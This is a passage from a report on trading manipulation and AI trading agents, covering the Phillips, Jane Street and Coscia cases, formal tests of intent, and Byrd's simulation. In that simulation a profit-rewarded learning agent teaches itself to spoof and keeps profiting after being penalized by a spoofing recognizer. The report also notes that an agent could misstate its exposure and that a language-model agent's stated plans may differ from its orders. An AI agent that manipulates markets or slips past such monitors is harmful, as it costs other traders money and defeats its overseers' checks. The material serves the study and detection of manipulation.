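Computer scientists had described an objective of this kind before the *Phillips* trial. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) describes parts of an agent's environment as "delicate" if they are hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate, such as a person's political beliefs or the market price of an asset. Under the paper's method, the developer diagrams the causal paths from the agent's action to its reward, then trains the agent only on the effects that do not pass through the delicate part. To exclude the other effects, the developer sets the delicate part to the value it would have had under some default behavior.

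They illustrate the method with an agent trying to reach an ice cream before it melts. The agent earns a reward of 1 for taking a long path and 10 for taking a short one, but a person is standing on the short path. An ordinary agent pushes the person into a river and takes the short path. An agent trained on the path-specific objective takes the long path, because the developer scores its choices as if the person were still there. If the person ends up in the river by accident, the agent takes the short path. Similarly, the law lets the owner of a barrier option collect if the rate crosses the barrier for reasons other than the owner's manipulation.

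The developer of a trading agent should treat the option's payoff as delicate, rather than the price as a whole. This cuts the path from order to price to option payoff but keeps the path from order to price to trading cost. The agent may still move the rate as a side effect of trading for other reasons, which the but-for test also allows.

Farquhar and colleagues tested the method on a simulated content recommender, not in a market. An ordinary recommender gradually made its users' tastes more predictable. Training on the path-specific objective slowed this change with no meaningful loss of accuracy and added less than 15% to training time. Tastes still changed, because users in this simulation became more interested in whatever they saw, and even random recommendations had an effect. The method removes the agent's incentive to cause an effect but does not prevent the effect. In a thin market,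 an agent with no incentive to break a barrier could still break it with a large, clumsy order.

### Formal definitions of intention

*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) offers a related definition of intention. An agent intends an outcome if some other action would become just as good once it was guaranteed to produce that outcome. If Phillips had been certain of receiving the $20 million without trading, he would have had no reason to buy $725 million worth of rand that night, so he intended to trigger the option. South African exporters received fewer rand for their dollars, but this was a side effect because he would have traded the same way without it.

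The definition builds on criteria proposed by Ashton. One is that an agent that intends an end also intends the means it uses to reach it. Phillips moved the exchange rate to collect the payout, so by this criterion he intended both. Ashton also separates direct intent, which requires that the agent want the outcome, from indirect intent, which includes side effects the agent is almost certain to cause. Ward and colleagues formalize direct intent. Judge Liman drew a similar line when he held that knowing a trade will affect the price does not make the trade manipulative.

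A test of intention and the but-for test can still give different answers when an agent has two reasons to trade. Suppose a purchase costs $1.5 million and brings two benefits, an option payout and a currency position the agent wants for its own sake. The agent gets neither if it does not trade.

| Value of the payout | Value of the position | Would it trade without the payout? | Does it intend the payout? |
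|---|---|---|---|
| $20 million | $1 million | No | Yes |
| $20 million | $5 million | Yes | Yes |
| $1 million | $5 million | Yes | No |

In the second row, waiting becomes as good as trading only when the agent is guaranteed both the payout and the position, so it intends both. But it would have made the purchase for the position alone, so the trade is not manipulative under Judge Liman's instruction. A developer who penalized every intended price effect would therefore forbid trades that the but-for test allows.

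The definition also has a version that relies only on behavior, in which an observer fixes an outcome in advance and sees whether the agent acts differently. Ward and colleagues apply it to game-playing agents trained to collect a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters put the coin in front of one of these agents, the agent still headed for the end, so it had not been acting to get the coin. For a trading agent, a tester could simulate a market in which the option has already paid and see whether the agent still buys. The *Phillips* record contains something similar, since Phillips stopped buying as soon as he had secured the payout.

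### Difficulties in using the comparison

P(0) is the hardest quantity to obtain because other traders respond to the agent. Morgan Stanley sold rand that night to hedge against the option's triggering, and it would probably have sold less if Phillips had stayed out of the market. A replay that deleted his purchases but kept those sales would make the rand too weak and exaggerate his effect. Live experiments cannot fully solve the problem either because, as Farquhar and colleagues point out, experiments alone cannot identify path-specific effects beyond a single time step. A simulation can, but its answer depends on how well the simulated traders imitate real ones.

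They offer three ways to approximate the missing path. The simplest is to freeze the delicate variable at its current value. But a rate frozen at 12.58 never reaches 12.50, so the option would look worthless and an honest agent would have no reason to hedge it. Another is to use a statistical model of how the rate usually moves, which would give the option a chance of paying out. They consider it most principled to simulate the market under a trusted default policy, such as one that sends no orders or follows an approved hedging plan.

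The work required depends on how the developer uses the comparison. To train an agent, the developer only has to replace the real objective with the comparison objective. To monitor an agent already trained on ordinary profit, the developer must train a second agent on the comparison objective and give both agents the same market conditions. Reinforcement learning can produce noticeably different policies from different random starting points, so the developer would have to train several agents on each objective and look for a consistent difference in their orders.

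The developer of a language-model agent can rerun a decision with altered instructions, for example by stating that the option has already paid. But the added sentence may affect the model in other ways. Ward and colleagues found that GPT-4, an OpenAI model, translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably alerted the model to the danger, although a naive reading of their behavioral test would imply that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A trading model told that its option had already paid might similarly become cautious because the statement resembled a test.

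When an agent has mixed purposes, it is hard to say how far its trades must differ from the second agent's to count as manipulation. Suppose the second agent would have bought $600 million of rand over two days, while the real one bought $725 million in an hour. The difference might reflect manipulation or slightly different estimates of trading costs. The phrase "at the same time and in the same manner" sets no tolerance for such differences, so the developer must choose one. The developer must also decide which legitimate aims to include in the comparison. An agent with a target for currency exposure could justify large purchases by misstating its current exposure, much as Phillips's edited risk report made his trades look like a closer match than they were. Like the estimate of fair value, the exposure figures should come from a system that the agent cannot alter.

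Finally, the comparison does not test for deception. Judge Liman told the jurors that a transaction is not manipulative when the market is fully aware of its terms and the purposes behind it. A trader who publicly announced that he would buy rand until his option triggered would fail the comparison without misleading anyone. DRW's bids in *Wilson* might also fail, even though Judge Sullivan found them sincere. An agent whose existing position did not gain from those bids might still have wanted the contracts, but it would have had less reason to bid electronically in the settlement window.

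The comparison can also miss manipulation. An agent that spread a false rumor and then traded on the reaction might show no difference between the two objectives, because the comparison changes only how the linked position responds to the agent's orders. A developer can accept some excess strictness in training, where it means losing a few profitable trades. A compliance officer who receives an alert from the comparison would still need evidence that the agent's orders misled someone before treating the trading as a violation of Rule 180.1.

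## Index trades and option profits: the Jane Street case in India

In July 2025 the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), the country's market regulator, accused the American trading firm Jane Street of moving a stock index to profit from options on it. Unlike the prosecutors in *Phillips*, who had the trader's own messages about his aim, SEBI inferred Jane Street's purpose mainly from the size, timing and results of its trades, which are often the only evidence a surveillance system has. The firm says it was practicing index arbitrage (buying an index where it is cheap and selling it where it is expensive), and no tribunal has decided who is right.

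### A small market that sets the value of a large one

The Bank Nifty index tracks 12 Indian bank stocks. A call option on it gains value when the index rises, and a put option gains when it falls. The options in this case expired weekly and paid out according to the stocks' average prices in the last 30 minutes of trading.

SEBI's order, reproduced in full in the National Stock Exchange of India's *SEBI order in the matter of Index manipulation by Jane Street* (2025), compares trading in index options with trading in the index's 12 stocks on January 17, 2024, an expiry day. Option trading, measured by delta, was 353 times as large as trading in the stocks. About 1.6 million people and firms traded the options, but only 4,675 traded all three of the top stocks. A firm that could move the stocks could therefore change the value of a far larger option position, and most option traders would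 see only the index.

### January 17, 2024

SEBI chose to study this day in detail because it was Jane Street's most profitable in Bank Nifty options. The index opened 3.2% down, and press reports attributed the fall to disappointing results from HDFC Bank. The table gives the firm's trades in billions of rupees (a billion rupees was worth about $12 million).

| Period | Bank stocks and futures | Bank Nifty options |
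|---|---|---|
| 9:15 to 11:47 | Bought 43.7 | Added 321 of exposure to a fall, by selling calls and buying puts |
| 11:49 to 15:30 | Sold 53.7 | Exposure peaked at 466 around 13:53; the firm then closed some options and let others expire |
| Result | Lost 0.6 | Gained 7.3 |

SEBI alleges that the morning purchases held the index up, so that Jane Street could sell calls at inflated prices and buy puts cheaply from traders who did not know why the index was rising. The afternoon sales pushed the index down and made the firm's options position more valuable. SEBI says it found this pattern on 15 days, on which the firm made 39.1 billion rupees from Bank Nifty options and lost 2.0 billion on the stocks and futures.

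Such a scheme could be profitable with only a small price effect. The 0.6 billion loss was 0.19% of the 321 billion of option exposure, equivalent to about 90 index points. If the stock trades improved the price of the options by more than that on average, the gain exceeded the loss. Alex Gerko, who runs the rival trading firm XTX, estimated that $200 million of one-sided trading would move the index by more than 0.4%, according to Global Trading's *SEBI draws the line between trading prowess and market manipulation*. Jane Street bought more than twice that amount, though over two and a half hours. The scheme could plausibly have been profitable, but that does not show that the firm intended it.

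### The price gap that arbitrage would close

Option prices contain their own estimate of the index. Buying a call and selling a put with the same strike, the price at which each can be exercised, has the same payoff as agreeing to buy the index at that strike. For options that expire within hours, interest hardly matters, so the implied index is

F = K + C − P

where K is the strike, C the price of the call and P the price of the put. The order lists enough prices to calculate F during the first eight minutes of trading. These are the figures for a strike of 47,000.

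| Minute | Call | Put | Implied index | Actual index | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:15 | 479.90 | 144.90 | 47,335 | 46,814 | 521 |
| 9:17 | 302.70 | 193.30 | 47,109 | 47,015 | 95 |
| 9:22 | 308.05 | 121.55 | 47,187 | 47,177 | 10 |

*More than arb*, an article in the trade magazine Risk.net, also reports a gap of more than 500 points at the open between the index's price in the options market and its price in the underlying stocks. An arbitrageur would sell the index through options at 47,335 and buy the stocks at 46,814, earning the 521-point difference, less costs, wherever the index finished. The index closed at 46,064, so the arbitrageur would gain 1,271 points on the options and lose 750 on the stocks. Jane Street also sold the index through options and bought the stocks.

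Arbitrage also explains the loss on the stocks. SEBI argues that the stock trades had no economic rationale on their own, and cites a 2018 Indian Supreme Court judgment stating that "nobody intentionally trades for loss". But an honest arbitrageur who bought 43.7 billion rupees of stock at 46,814 and sold at the close would have lost about 0.7 billion, slightly more than Jane Street did. The stand-alone profitability criterion from *Wilson* would wrongly flag this arbitrageur too, unless the monitor applied it to the stocks and the matching options together.

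The position sizes are harder to explain as arbitrage, in which the two sides should be roughly equal. Jane Street added 7.3 times as much option exposure as stock. Even if it had captured the widest price gap on all the stock it bought, it would have earned only about 0.5 billion rupees. Capturing that gap on all 321 billion rupees of option exposure would have earned 3.6 billion, about half of what it made. Much of the profit must have come from an unhedged bet that the index would fall.

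The timing only partly fits arbitrage. The gap had almost closed by 9:22, yet the firm kept buying until 11:47. The order gives no option prices for the rest of the morning, so the gap may have reopened. An arbitrageur would normally hold the stocks until the last half hour and then sell them evenly, to receive the average price at which the options settle. Jane Street started selling at 11:49, while its option exposure was still growing, so it was removing its hedge as its risk increased. Its purchases also did not match the index weights, since HDFC Bank, the largest member, made up only 7% of them.

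In an August 2024 letter to SEBI, Jane Street said some of its trades were meant to "remove unwanted delta". Buying stocks does offset a bet on a fall, but the firm was adding to that bet seven times as fast as its purchases were offsetting it.

A third possibility is that the trades came from separate strategies. According to a source in *More than arb*, Jane Street ran other strategies in parallel with the arbitrage. One might have bought cheap stocks against expensive options while another predicted a fall and bet on it, which would explain the large option position without any manipulation. The result of the but-for test would then depend on whether the firm would have traded the stocks the same way without the larger bet. The forecasts and code behind the orders, which the developer of a trading agent can preserve, would be better evidence of this than the trades themselves.

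### Trading near the close

SEBI separately alleges "extended marking the close" on three other Bank Nifty expiry days. On July 10, 2024, Jane Street sold 28 billion rupees of bank stocks, stock futures and index futures between 14:30 and 15:30, and accounted for more than a third of trading in the stock futures. Over the same hour, its options exposure to a fall in the index grew from 272 billion to 442 billion rupees.

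Arbitrage is a weaker explanation here because both sets of trades would gain from a fall, whereas an arbitrageur's two positions offset each other. The firm might have been selling stock futures it had held to hedge expiring options, but then it would not have needed to add to its options.

The evidence that these sales lowered the index is also weak. SEBI describes a sharp decline late in the session, but by its own figures the Bank Nifty future was at 52,283 when the firm started selling it and 52,312 when it stopped. *Jane Street Denies Market Manipulation to India Securities Court* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026) reports that the firm's lawyer, Darius Khambata, similarly argued to the Securities Appellate Tribunal in October 2026 that index stocks rose as the firm sold. The sales could still have had an effect, since prices might have risen further without them.

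In February 2025 the National Stock Exchange, on SEBI's instructions, warned Jane Street to avoid large option positions and this pattern of trading. SEBI alleges that the firm marked the close again on three days that May, using the broader Nifty 50 index. On May 15 it bought 74 billion rupees of stock and index futures while building a large option bet on a rise. It did not buy the shares themselves, which SEBI interprets as an attempt to look compliant. A trading agent with a hard limit on share purchases near the close could also buy futures instead, so the limit would have to cover every instrument that can move the index.

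### Problems with SEBI's measurements

To measure influence, SEBI compared the price of each Jane Street trade with the last traded price and added up the differences. For ICICI Bank on the morning of January 17, the differences added up to +1,653 rupees for the firm's trades and −1,659 for everyone else's, although the stock traded at about 1,000 rupees and fell by only 6. For the index, Jane Street's total was +49,048 points, which was more than the level of the index.

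These totals show how often a trader accepted the other side's price to trade immediately, not how much the trader moved the price. Suppose a stock's best bid is 99.95 and its best offer is 100.05, and one trader buying at the offer alternates with others selling at the bid. Each purchase scores +0.10 and each sale −0.10. After 1,000 rounds the buyer's score is +100, but the price has not moved. An arbitrageur hurrying to close a gap constantly accepts the other side's price.

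Another problem is that SEBI chose which days to examine partly by profit. It started with the 30 days on which Jane Street made the most from Bank Nifty options, kept the 19 that were expiry days and, after closer review, settled on 18. The first step would have excluded days on which the same trades lost money. SEBI says it relies on the trading patterns and does not treat profit as proof, but a fair test of how often the pattern occurs, and whether it is profitable, would include every expiry day.

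Jane Street says earlier official reviews support it. *Jane Street files appeal in SAT, says Sebi probe 'biased, pre-determined'* (Tiwari) reports that the firm told the tribunal SEBI's surveillance department could not establish favorable influence on prices in over 90% of the trading periods it examined. *Jane Street tells SAT Sebi, NSE probes found no evidence of manipulation* (Kochuveedan, 2026) reports that this review and one by the exchange covered January 2023 to April 2024. So they included January 17 but not the July 2024 or May 2025 trades. The department's failure to establish influence is also weaker than a finding that there was none.

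### What has been decided

SEBI issued the order without first hearing Jane Street and described its conclusions as prima facie, meaning based on a first view of the evidence. India's rules forbid manipulating a benchmark price and knowingly creating a misleading appearance of trading. SEBI inferred intent on the balance of probability. Sumit Agrawal, a former SEBI official, told DealStreetAsia that in court the regulator would face the high bar of proving "not just impact, but intent".

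The order barred Jane Street from India's securities markets and impounded 48.4 billion rupees, or about $570 million by Fortune's (2025) conversion. That sum matches the firm's option profits on the 21 days in question. Jane Street deposited the money in July 2025, which ended the trading bar under the terms in SEBI's *Update on the Jane Street Interim Order* (2025). By October 2026 the firm had not resumed trading in India.

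Jane Street appealed in September 2025, and the hearings in autumn 2026 concerned its access to documents. It wants order logs with timestamps, prices, quantities and counterparties. SEBI replied that it had already provided the material it relied on, and that counterparties are irrelevant because it does not allege collusion. On October 21, 2026, the tribunal reserved its decision on that dispute, according to Business Standard's *Jane Street appeal* (2026). SEBI said its investigation was continuing. The trades are documented, but the claims that they were manipulative and the gains unlawful remain allegations.

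### What a monitor could compute

The dispute over documents also matters for monitoring, because a firm cannot calculate its effect on prices from its own records alone.

| Measurement | Expected in index arbitrage | Expected in the alleged scheme | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option exposure divided by stock exposure | About 1 | Well above 1 | The firm's positions |
| Loss on stocks compared with gain on options | Difference close to the original price gap | Gain far larger than the gap explains | The firm's trades and public prices |
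| Timing of stock purchases | While options imply a higher index | While the firm builds its option bet, whatever the gap | The firm's trades and public prices |
| Share of trading volume | Low enough to limit costs | High enough to move prices | The firm's trades and public volumes |
| Effect on the index | An unwanted cost | The source of profit | The whole market's orders and a model of how others would have traded |

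No single row of the table is enough to identify manipulation. The exposure ratio alone fails for a trader who buys only options, because he has no stock position to compare them with and has not traded the stocks. A detector should look for a high exposure ratio together with a large share of stock trading and purchases that continue after the gap has closed.

A monitor must also combine accounts. SEBI treated four Jane Street companies as one group because they were under common control. One of them, an Indian company, bought and sold the shares within the day, while foreign affiliates held large futures and options positions. If a firm had one agent trade stocks and another trade options, a monitor watching only one of them would miss the connection between their trades.

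Gerko suggests cutting every position to a hundredth of its size, a test that a developer could run in a simulator. Let x be the amount of stock bought, H the option exposure, g the price gap and λ the price impact of each unit of stock. Arbitrage earns roughly g − λx per unit, so profit per unit rises as x shrinks. The alleged scheme gains about λxH from moving the index, so cutting both x and H by a factor of 100 cuts that gain by a factor of 10,000. Trading fees fall only by a factor of about 100, so the scheme becomes unprofitable. A strategy that combined manipulation with a good forecast could still pass, because the forecast would remain profitable at the smaller size. The developer would need to simulate the stock trades separately to see whether they were worth making without their effect on the options.

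## Orders meant to be cancelled: Coscia's program and a learning agent that spoofed

None of DRW's electronic bids in *Wilson* traded, yet the judge found that the firm wanted them to. Michael Coscia, another futures trader, also posted large orders that almost never traded, and in 2015 a jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud. The law distinguishes the two cases by what each trader planned to do with an order when he sent it. Prosecutors could show the jury Coscia's plan because he had a programmer write it into software. A trading agent can learn the same plan without anyone writing it down.

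### Coscia's program

In *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017), the Seventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld Coscia's conviction and described how his software traded. To sell, the software placed a small sell order slightly above the market price, then much larger buy orders at rising prices. Other traders took the large orders as a sign of demand and paid the higher price. The software then canceled the large orders and did the reverse to buy back at a lower price.

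In one copper trade, the software placed the small order to sell five contracts at $3.2755 a pound and large bids at prices rising from $3.2740 to $3.2750. After selling the five contracts, it bid $3.2750 to buy five back and placed offers for 184 contracts, first at $3.2770 and then at $3.2765. It bought the five contracts and canceled the offers. The whole sequence took about two-thirds of a second. A copper contract covers 25,000 pounds, so the profit was $62.50, but the software repeated such sequences tens of thousands of times in about ten weeks and earned Coscia $1.4 million.

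The programmer, Jeremiah Park, testified that Coscia wanted the large orders to act "like a decoy" and get a reaction from other firms' algorithms. The software canceled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds. It also canceled them if part of a large order traded, or as soon as the small order had traded completely. When the CFTC asked Coscia why the small orders had no comparable rules, he answered, "That's just how it was programmed."

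Coscia's trading records matched the program's design. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, 35.61% of his small orders traded, compared with 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed in the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Alex Gerko of XTX testified that his firm had probably lost "low hundreds of thousands of dollars". The trial judge sentenced Coscia to 36 months in prison.

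Coscia argued that his orders were real because anyone quick enough could trade against them, and some traders did. The Seventh Circuit replied that real orders can still create an illusion of market movement.

### Spoofing as fraud

Traders can also spoof by hand, as Gregg Smith and Michael Nowak did when they traded precious metals futures at JPMorgan. The Justice Department's *Former J.P. Morgan Traders Convicted of Fraud, Attempted Price Manipulation, and Spoofing* describes a scheme that lasted more than eight years and involved thousands of trading sequences. In August 2025, the Seventh Circuit's *United States v. Gregg Smith* (2025) upheld their convictions and that of a former colleague, Christopher Jordan. The table compares the orders that prosecutors considered genuine with those they considered spoofs. Coscia's figures are numbers of orders, and the others are numbers of contracts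 in a sample of trading episodes.

| Trader | Genuine orders filled | Spoof orders filled |
|---|---|---|
| Coscia, Chicago Mercantile Exchange | 35.61% | 0.08% |
| Coscia, Intercontinental Exchange | About 52% | 0.5% |
| Smith | 79.11% | 0.18% |
| Nowak | 90.11% | 0.22% |

The three traders argued that spoofing is not fraud, because the people who traded with them got the trades they had agreed to, at the agreed price. The court disagreed. Earlier in 2025, the US Supreme Court had decided in *Kousisis v. United States* that using a material misstatement to trick someone into a contract can be fraud even without economic loss. A spoofer's misstatement is implied, since other traders assume that whoever places an order wants to trade.

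The law firm Quinn Emanuel objects that a spoof order was hardly a false statement, because anyone who accepted it could have held the trader to it. This objection is weak when the trader withdraws the order whenever someone is likely to accept it, because the order, though legally binding, then gives other traders almost no chance to trade against it.

Jordan admitted spoofing but had told an FBI agent he did not think it was wrong. The court held that this belief was no defense to wire fraud, so a specification for wire fraud by spoofing can leave out the trader's knowledge of the law and focus on his plan for the order. In *Phillips*, by contrast, the judge required jurors to find that the defendant knew his conduct was unlawful.

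### Why canceling is not the offense

Coscia pointed out that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders. Market makers have to cancel often because every change in the market leaves some of their quotes at the wrong price. A high cancellation rate therefore cannot define spoofing. The Seventh Circuit contrasted Coscia's large orders with fill-or-kill orders, which the sender wants to trade but the exchange cancels unless they trade in full immediately.

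Nearly every order comes with some condition for canceling it, and defendants have tried to use this in their defense. Smith and Nowak argued that they meant to cancel only if their order on the other side of the market traded first. The Seventh Circuit answered that intent depends on what the trader plans when he places the order, and that someone who is conditionally willing to trade does not intend to cancel. The trial judge had told the jurors to look for an unconditional purpose to cancel, and they still convicted.

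The condition for canceling therefore matters more than the cancellation itself. Suppose 300 shares are waiting at the best bid of $9.99, and two traders who both consider that a good price each join the queue with a bid for 5,000 shares. Trader A will cancel if the price moves away, while Trader B will cancel if his bid is about to be filled. The table shows what happens to each bid separately.

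| What happens next | Trader A | Trader B |
|---|---|---|
| The best bid rises to $10.04 | Cancels, and bids again nearer the new price | Leaves the bid, which is in no danger of trading |
| Instead, sellers take 250 of the 300 shares ahead | Leaves the bid | Cancels |
| Sellers then offer another 5,050 shares at $9.99 | Buys 5,000 shares | Buys nothing |

If the price moves away 98 times in 100, A cancels 98% of her bids and B eventually cancels all of his, so their cancellation rates are almost the same. They differ clearly only on the rare occasions when a seller reaches the front of the queue.

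An honest market maker may also withdraw a bid as sellers approach, because heavy selling often means the price is about to fall. A fair comparison must therefore hold the trader's estimate of value constant and test whether he still withdraws a bid that is about to trade at a price he likes.

Coscia's software also canceled its large bids just when its small order had sold five contracts. A market maker who has just made such a sale is usually keener to buy, to restore his holdings.

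### Finding the plan in a trained policy

The appeals court treated the cancellation rules in Coscia's software as strong evidence of intent. A trained policy has no such rules for an inspector to read, only numbers that determine the agent's action in each state. An inspector can still find out what the agent was going to do with an order by running the same policy in simulated states that might have followed. This works only if the developer has saved the version that sent the order, because further training can change what the policy does.

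For example, the inspector could create two states with the same estimated value, holdings and time of day, but with 5,000 shares ahead of the agent's bid in one and 50 in the other. An agent that keeps the bid in the first state and cancels it in the second is avoiding a trade. Another pair of states could differ only in whether the agent's small order on the other side has traded. The inspector should repeat both comparisons across many prices and market conditions, since a single cancellation can have an innocent explanation.

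The inspector can also check whether the agent would prefer its order to be filled. *Information-based models in centralised and decentralised exchanges* (García Arenas, 2025) treats spoofing as the kind of order-book manipulation in which a market maker would rather not have the manipulative order filled. Let F be the agent's expected future reward if the order fills now, and N its expected reward if the order disappears unfilled. If F is less than N when the agent sends the order, the agent expects to do better without the trade, and its most likely reason for sending the order is the effect on other traders. A former colleague gave the jury in Smith's case evidence of the same preference, testifying that Smith once threw his glasses at his screen when someone traded against a spoof order.

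Both methods have limits. An agent that always cancels in time has rarely had an order filled, so its estimate of F may be poor, and its behavior in a simulation is better evidence. If a policy receives no information about its place in the queue, changing the number of shares ahead of its order will have no effect, and the inspector must run longer simulations to see whether its orders ever trade. An inspector of a language-model agent should also observe the orders it sends in the simulator, because its stated plans may not match its actions.

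### A simulated market and a spoofing recognizer

An agent rewarded only for profit can learn to spoof, as Byrd found in *Learning Not to Spoof* (2022). He used ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which software traders send orders to an artificial stock exchange. The market contained 500 traders who bid and offered randomly around private valuations, 500 who bought below their own valuation and sold above it, and 10 fast imbalance traders. The imbalance traders were the natural victims of spoofing because they predicted price changes from the balance of waiting orders.

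Byrd first wrote a spoofing program by hand. It bought shares and posted bids just below the best bid, then moved the bids with the market while keeping them from being filled. Once the price had risen, it sold the shares and canceled the bids. He ran 1,160 simulated trading days with different settings, and spoofing made money at the expense of the imbalance traders.

Byrd used these simulations to train a recognizer, a neural network that scores a series of actions from 0 to 1, with higher scores for those that look more like spoofing. He divided each trader's orders and cancellations into sequences of 20. The spoofing program had produced 84,666 of the 2.6 million sequences, or about 3%. The final recognizer used only whether each action placed or canceled an order and whether that order was to buy or sell. On data it had not seen in training, it missed one of roughly 17,000 spoofing sequences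 and flagged 36 sequences that were not spoofing.

That accuracy is weak evidence about real markets. Every spoofing example came from variations of one hand-written strategy, and the label recorded which program had sent the orders. Public market data do not identify traders or reveal their plans. Byrd's tests of other inputs also suggest that the task was unusually simple, since order size alone caught only 8% of the spoofing sequences and price alone was useless. *Learning the Spoofability of Limit Order Books With Interpretable Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Fabre and Challet, 2025) uses order-level data, focusing on cryptocurrency exchanges. Its network predicts price movements from measures that include the size of new orders and their distance from the best price.

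### How the learning agent came to spoof

Byrd then replaced the hand-written program with an agent trained by Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. The agent keeps an estimate, called Q, of the total future reward from taking each action in each state. Its states were combinations of yes-or-no facts, such as whether it held shares, whether it had open orders and whether selling now would reach its profit target. It had six actions:

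- buy immediately
- bid slightly below the current price
- sell its shares
- cancel its open orders
- cancel and replace its bid
- do nothing

The agent's reward was the gain or loss in dollars whenever it sold its shares, minus a small fee for each message to the exchange. The reward had no term for other traders or the market price. Byrd trained each agent for 10 simulated days and tested it on 10 more, repeating the experiment 10 times.

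Training can reinforce spoofing even though no single action is a spoof. Suppose the agent already holds shares and, while exploring, posts a bid for a $1 fee. The imbalance traders see more demand and buy, the price rises, and the agent sells its shares for a $1,000 gain. With a discount factor of 0.99, Q-learning gives the bid a value of about 0.99 × 1,000 − 1 = $989, even though the bid never traded. The agent will then post such bids more often when it holds shares.

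Byrd first gave the agent only three of the six actions: buying immediately, selling and doing nothing. Without waiting bids or cancellations it could not spoof, and it earned an average of $405 a day. With all six actions, it earned between $23,644 and $120,997 a day, depending on the size of its waiting bids. The recognizer's average output for this agent was 0.755, close to the 0.842 for a fixed policy that Byrd had written to spoof. Much of the agent's profit came from the imbalance traders. Byrd concluded that the agent had learned to spoof. It also suffered rare but very large losses, which he thinks occurred when its waiting bids traded by accident.

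The conclusion is convincing, although Byrd did not report testing what the agent would do when a bid was about to trade. The simulation also favored spoofing by giving the agent a speed advantage, which makes it much easier to cancel an order before someone accepts it. The agent's messages reached the exchange in 33 nanoseconds, while the fastest imbalance trader's took at least 21 microseconds, more than 600 times as long.

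The imbalance traders lost far more than the agent gained. When it used bids of 2,500 shares, the agent earned $61,764 a day. Nine imbalance traders lost an average of $756,587 each, and the tenth, which was nearest the exchange, lost $214,718. Their losses totaled about $7 million, of which the agent received less than 1%. Almost all the rest went to the other 1,000 traders, who did not spoof but benefited from the distorted prices. At Coscia's sentencing, the court used his gain as a substitute for his victims' losses. In this simulation, the same method would have understated the losses by a factor of more than 100.

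### Using the recognizer as a training penalty

Byrd tried two ways of discouraging the agent from spoofing. The first, reward shaping, reduces the reward for a profitable sale:

r′ = r × (1 − Θ)

where r is the original reward and Θ is the recognizer's output for the agent's last 20 actions. A $1,000 gain counts as $100 if Θ is 0.9.

The second method, action reranking, applies before each action. The agent adds each possible action to its recent history, and the recognizer scores the result. The probability of choosing an action a is then proportional to

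exp(Q(a) × (1 − Θ(a)))

For example, suppose posting a bid has a Q of 3 and a recognizer output of 0.9, while doing nothing has a Q of 1 and an output of 0. If these are the only choices, the agent posts the bid 88% of the time without reranking and 33% of the time with it.

The table gives the average results per simulated day. The last column is the average for the nine slower imbalance traders.

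| Experimental trader | Recognizer output | Profit | Result for each imbalance trader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written honest policy | 0.000 | $517 | −$1,654 |
| Hand-written spoofing policy | 0.842 | $48,627 | −$158,853 |
| Learning agent with three actions | 0.000 | $405 | −$1,776 |
| Learning agent with six actions | 0.755 | $61,764 | −$756,587 |
| Six actions with reward shaping | 0.072 | $19,987 | −$86,130 |
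| Six actions with reranking | 0.043 | $21,871 | −$83,964 |

Both methods cut the recognizer's output by at least 90% and eliminated the agent's very large losses. The agent still made about a third of the profit it had earned without either method. Byrd concluded that it had remained profitable without learning to spoof.

The last column gives a reason to doubt this. The imbalance traders still lost almost 50 times as much to the penalized agents as to an agent that could not spoof. The penalized agents also earned about 40 times as much as the honest ones. Waiting bids have honest uses, such as buying at a slightly lower price, but a gain that large would need another explanation. The honest traders in the table never posted waiting bids, so the experiment doesn't show what an agent could earn by using them honestly.

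Byrd acknowledges that for this experiment he equates spoofing with a high recognizer output, and that the guidance can only inhibit behavior the recognizer detects. The results therefore show that training reduced the recognized behavior, but not how much spoofing remained. A developer could check for remaining spoofing by rerunning the simulation with the agent's waiting bids hidden from the imbalance traders. Hiding the bids should eliminate profit from a false impression of demand but preserve most of the profit from honest trading. This applies the but-for test to the display of an order instead of an option's payoff.

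The formulas also have weaknesses. Reward shaping can reduce a gain to zero but never below it. If spoofing earns $60,000 and honest trading earns $400, the recognizer's output must exceed 0.993 before honest trading becomes the better choice. Subtracting a penalty from the reward instead, as in r − c·m, can make spoofing worse than doing nothing. Reranking never blocks an action completely, and when Q is negative it makes a flagged action more likely, because multiplying Q by 1 − Θ brings it closer to zero.

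A hard limit on orders would avoid these problems, but it can also stop honest trades. *TradeGauntlet* (2026), which lists Byrd's experiment among its forerunners, compares such order-level controls.

### Evidence from real order books

Byrd's agent learned in an artificial market, so its success might have depended on how he programmed the other traders. In *Spoofing Order Books with Learning Algorithms* (2023), Cartea, Chang and García-Arenas used a mathematical model to study when spoofing would be a market maker's best strategy. Under those conditions, any algorithm that found the best strategy would spoof. The model rewards the market maker for profit and penalizes it for holding a large inventory, and none of its available actions is labeled as spoofing.

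Their model depends on volume imbalance,

ω = (V_b − V_a) / (V_b + V_a)

where V_b is the number of shares waiting at the best bid and V_a the number at the best offer. They call the book buy-heavy when ω is above 1/3. If 300 shares are waiting on each side, ω is 0. A new bid for 700 shares raises it to 0.54.

Other traders respond to this imbalance. In Nasdaq data from April 2023, market orders to buy Apple shares arrived at a rate of 0.525 per second when the book was buy-heavy and 0.060 per second when it was sell-heavy. The orders were smaller in a buy-heavy book, but total buying was still almost four times as high. A market maker with shares to sell is therefore more likely to find a buyer if it first adds a large bid.

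For every stock they examined, Cartea and colleagues found a range of inventory preferences for which an algorithm would learn to spoof. The more inventory risk the market maker tolerated, the more often its best strategy included spoofing, because it was penalized less for the inventory from an accidental fill. A developer who relaxes an agent's inventory penalty to increase profits could therefore make it more likely to manipulate the market. The result assumes that a large order tilts the order book. It also describes the best strategy in a model, so it does not establish that deployed agents are spoofing.

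In some situations the model's market maker welcomed a fill on its large order, because it expected to reverse the trade quickly at a profit. The 2023 paper called this spoofing too. In his later thesis, García Arenas uses the broader term "manipulation" and reserves "spoofing" for orders that the market maker does not want filled. This narrower definition of spoofing is closer to the statute, since a trader who hopes an order will be filled does not intend to cancel it. A detector that reacts only to large orders followed by orders on the other side would not distinguish orders the trader wants filled from orders it does not.

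### False signals outside the order book

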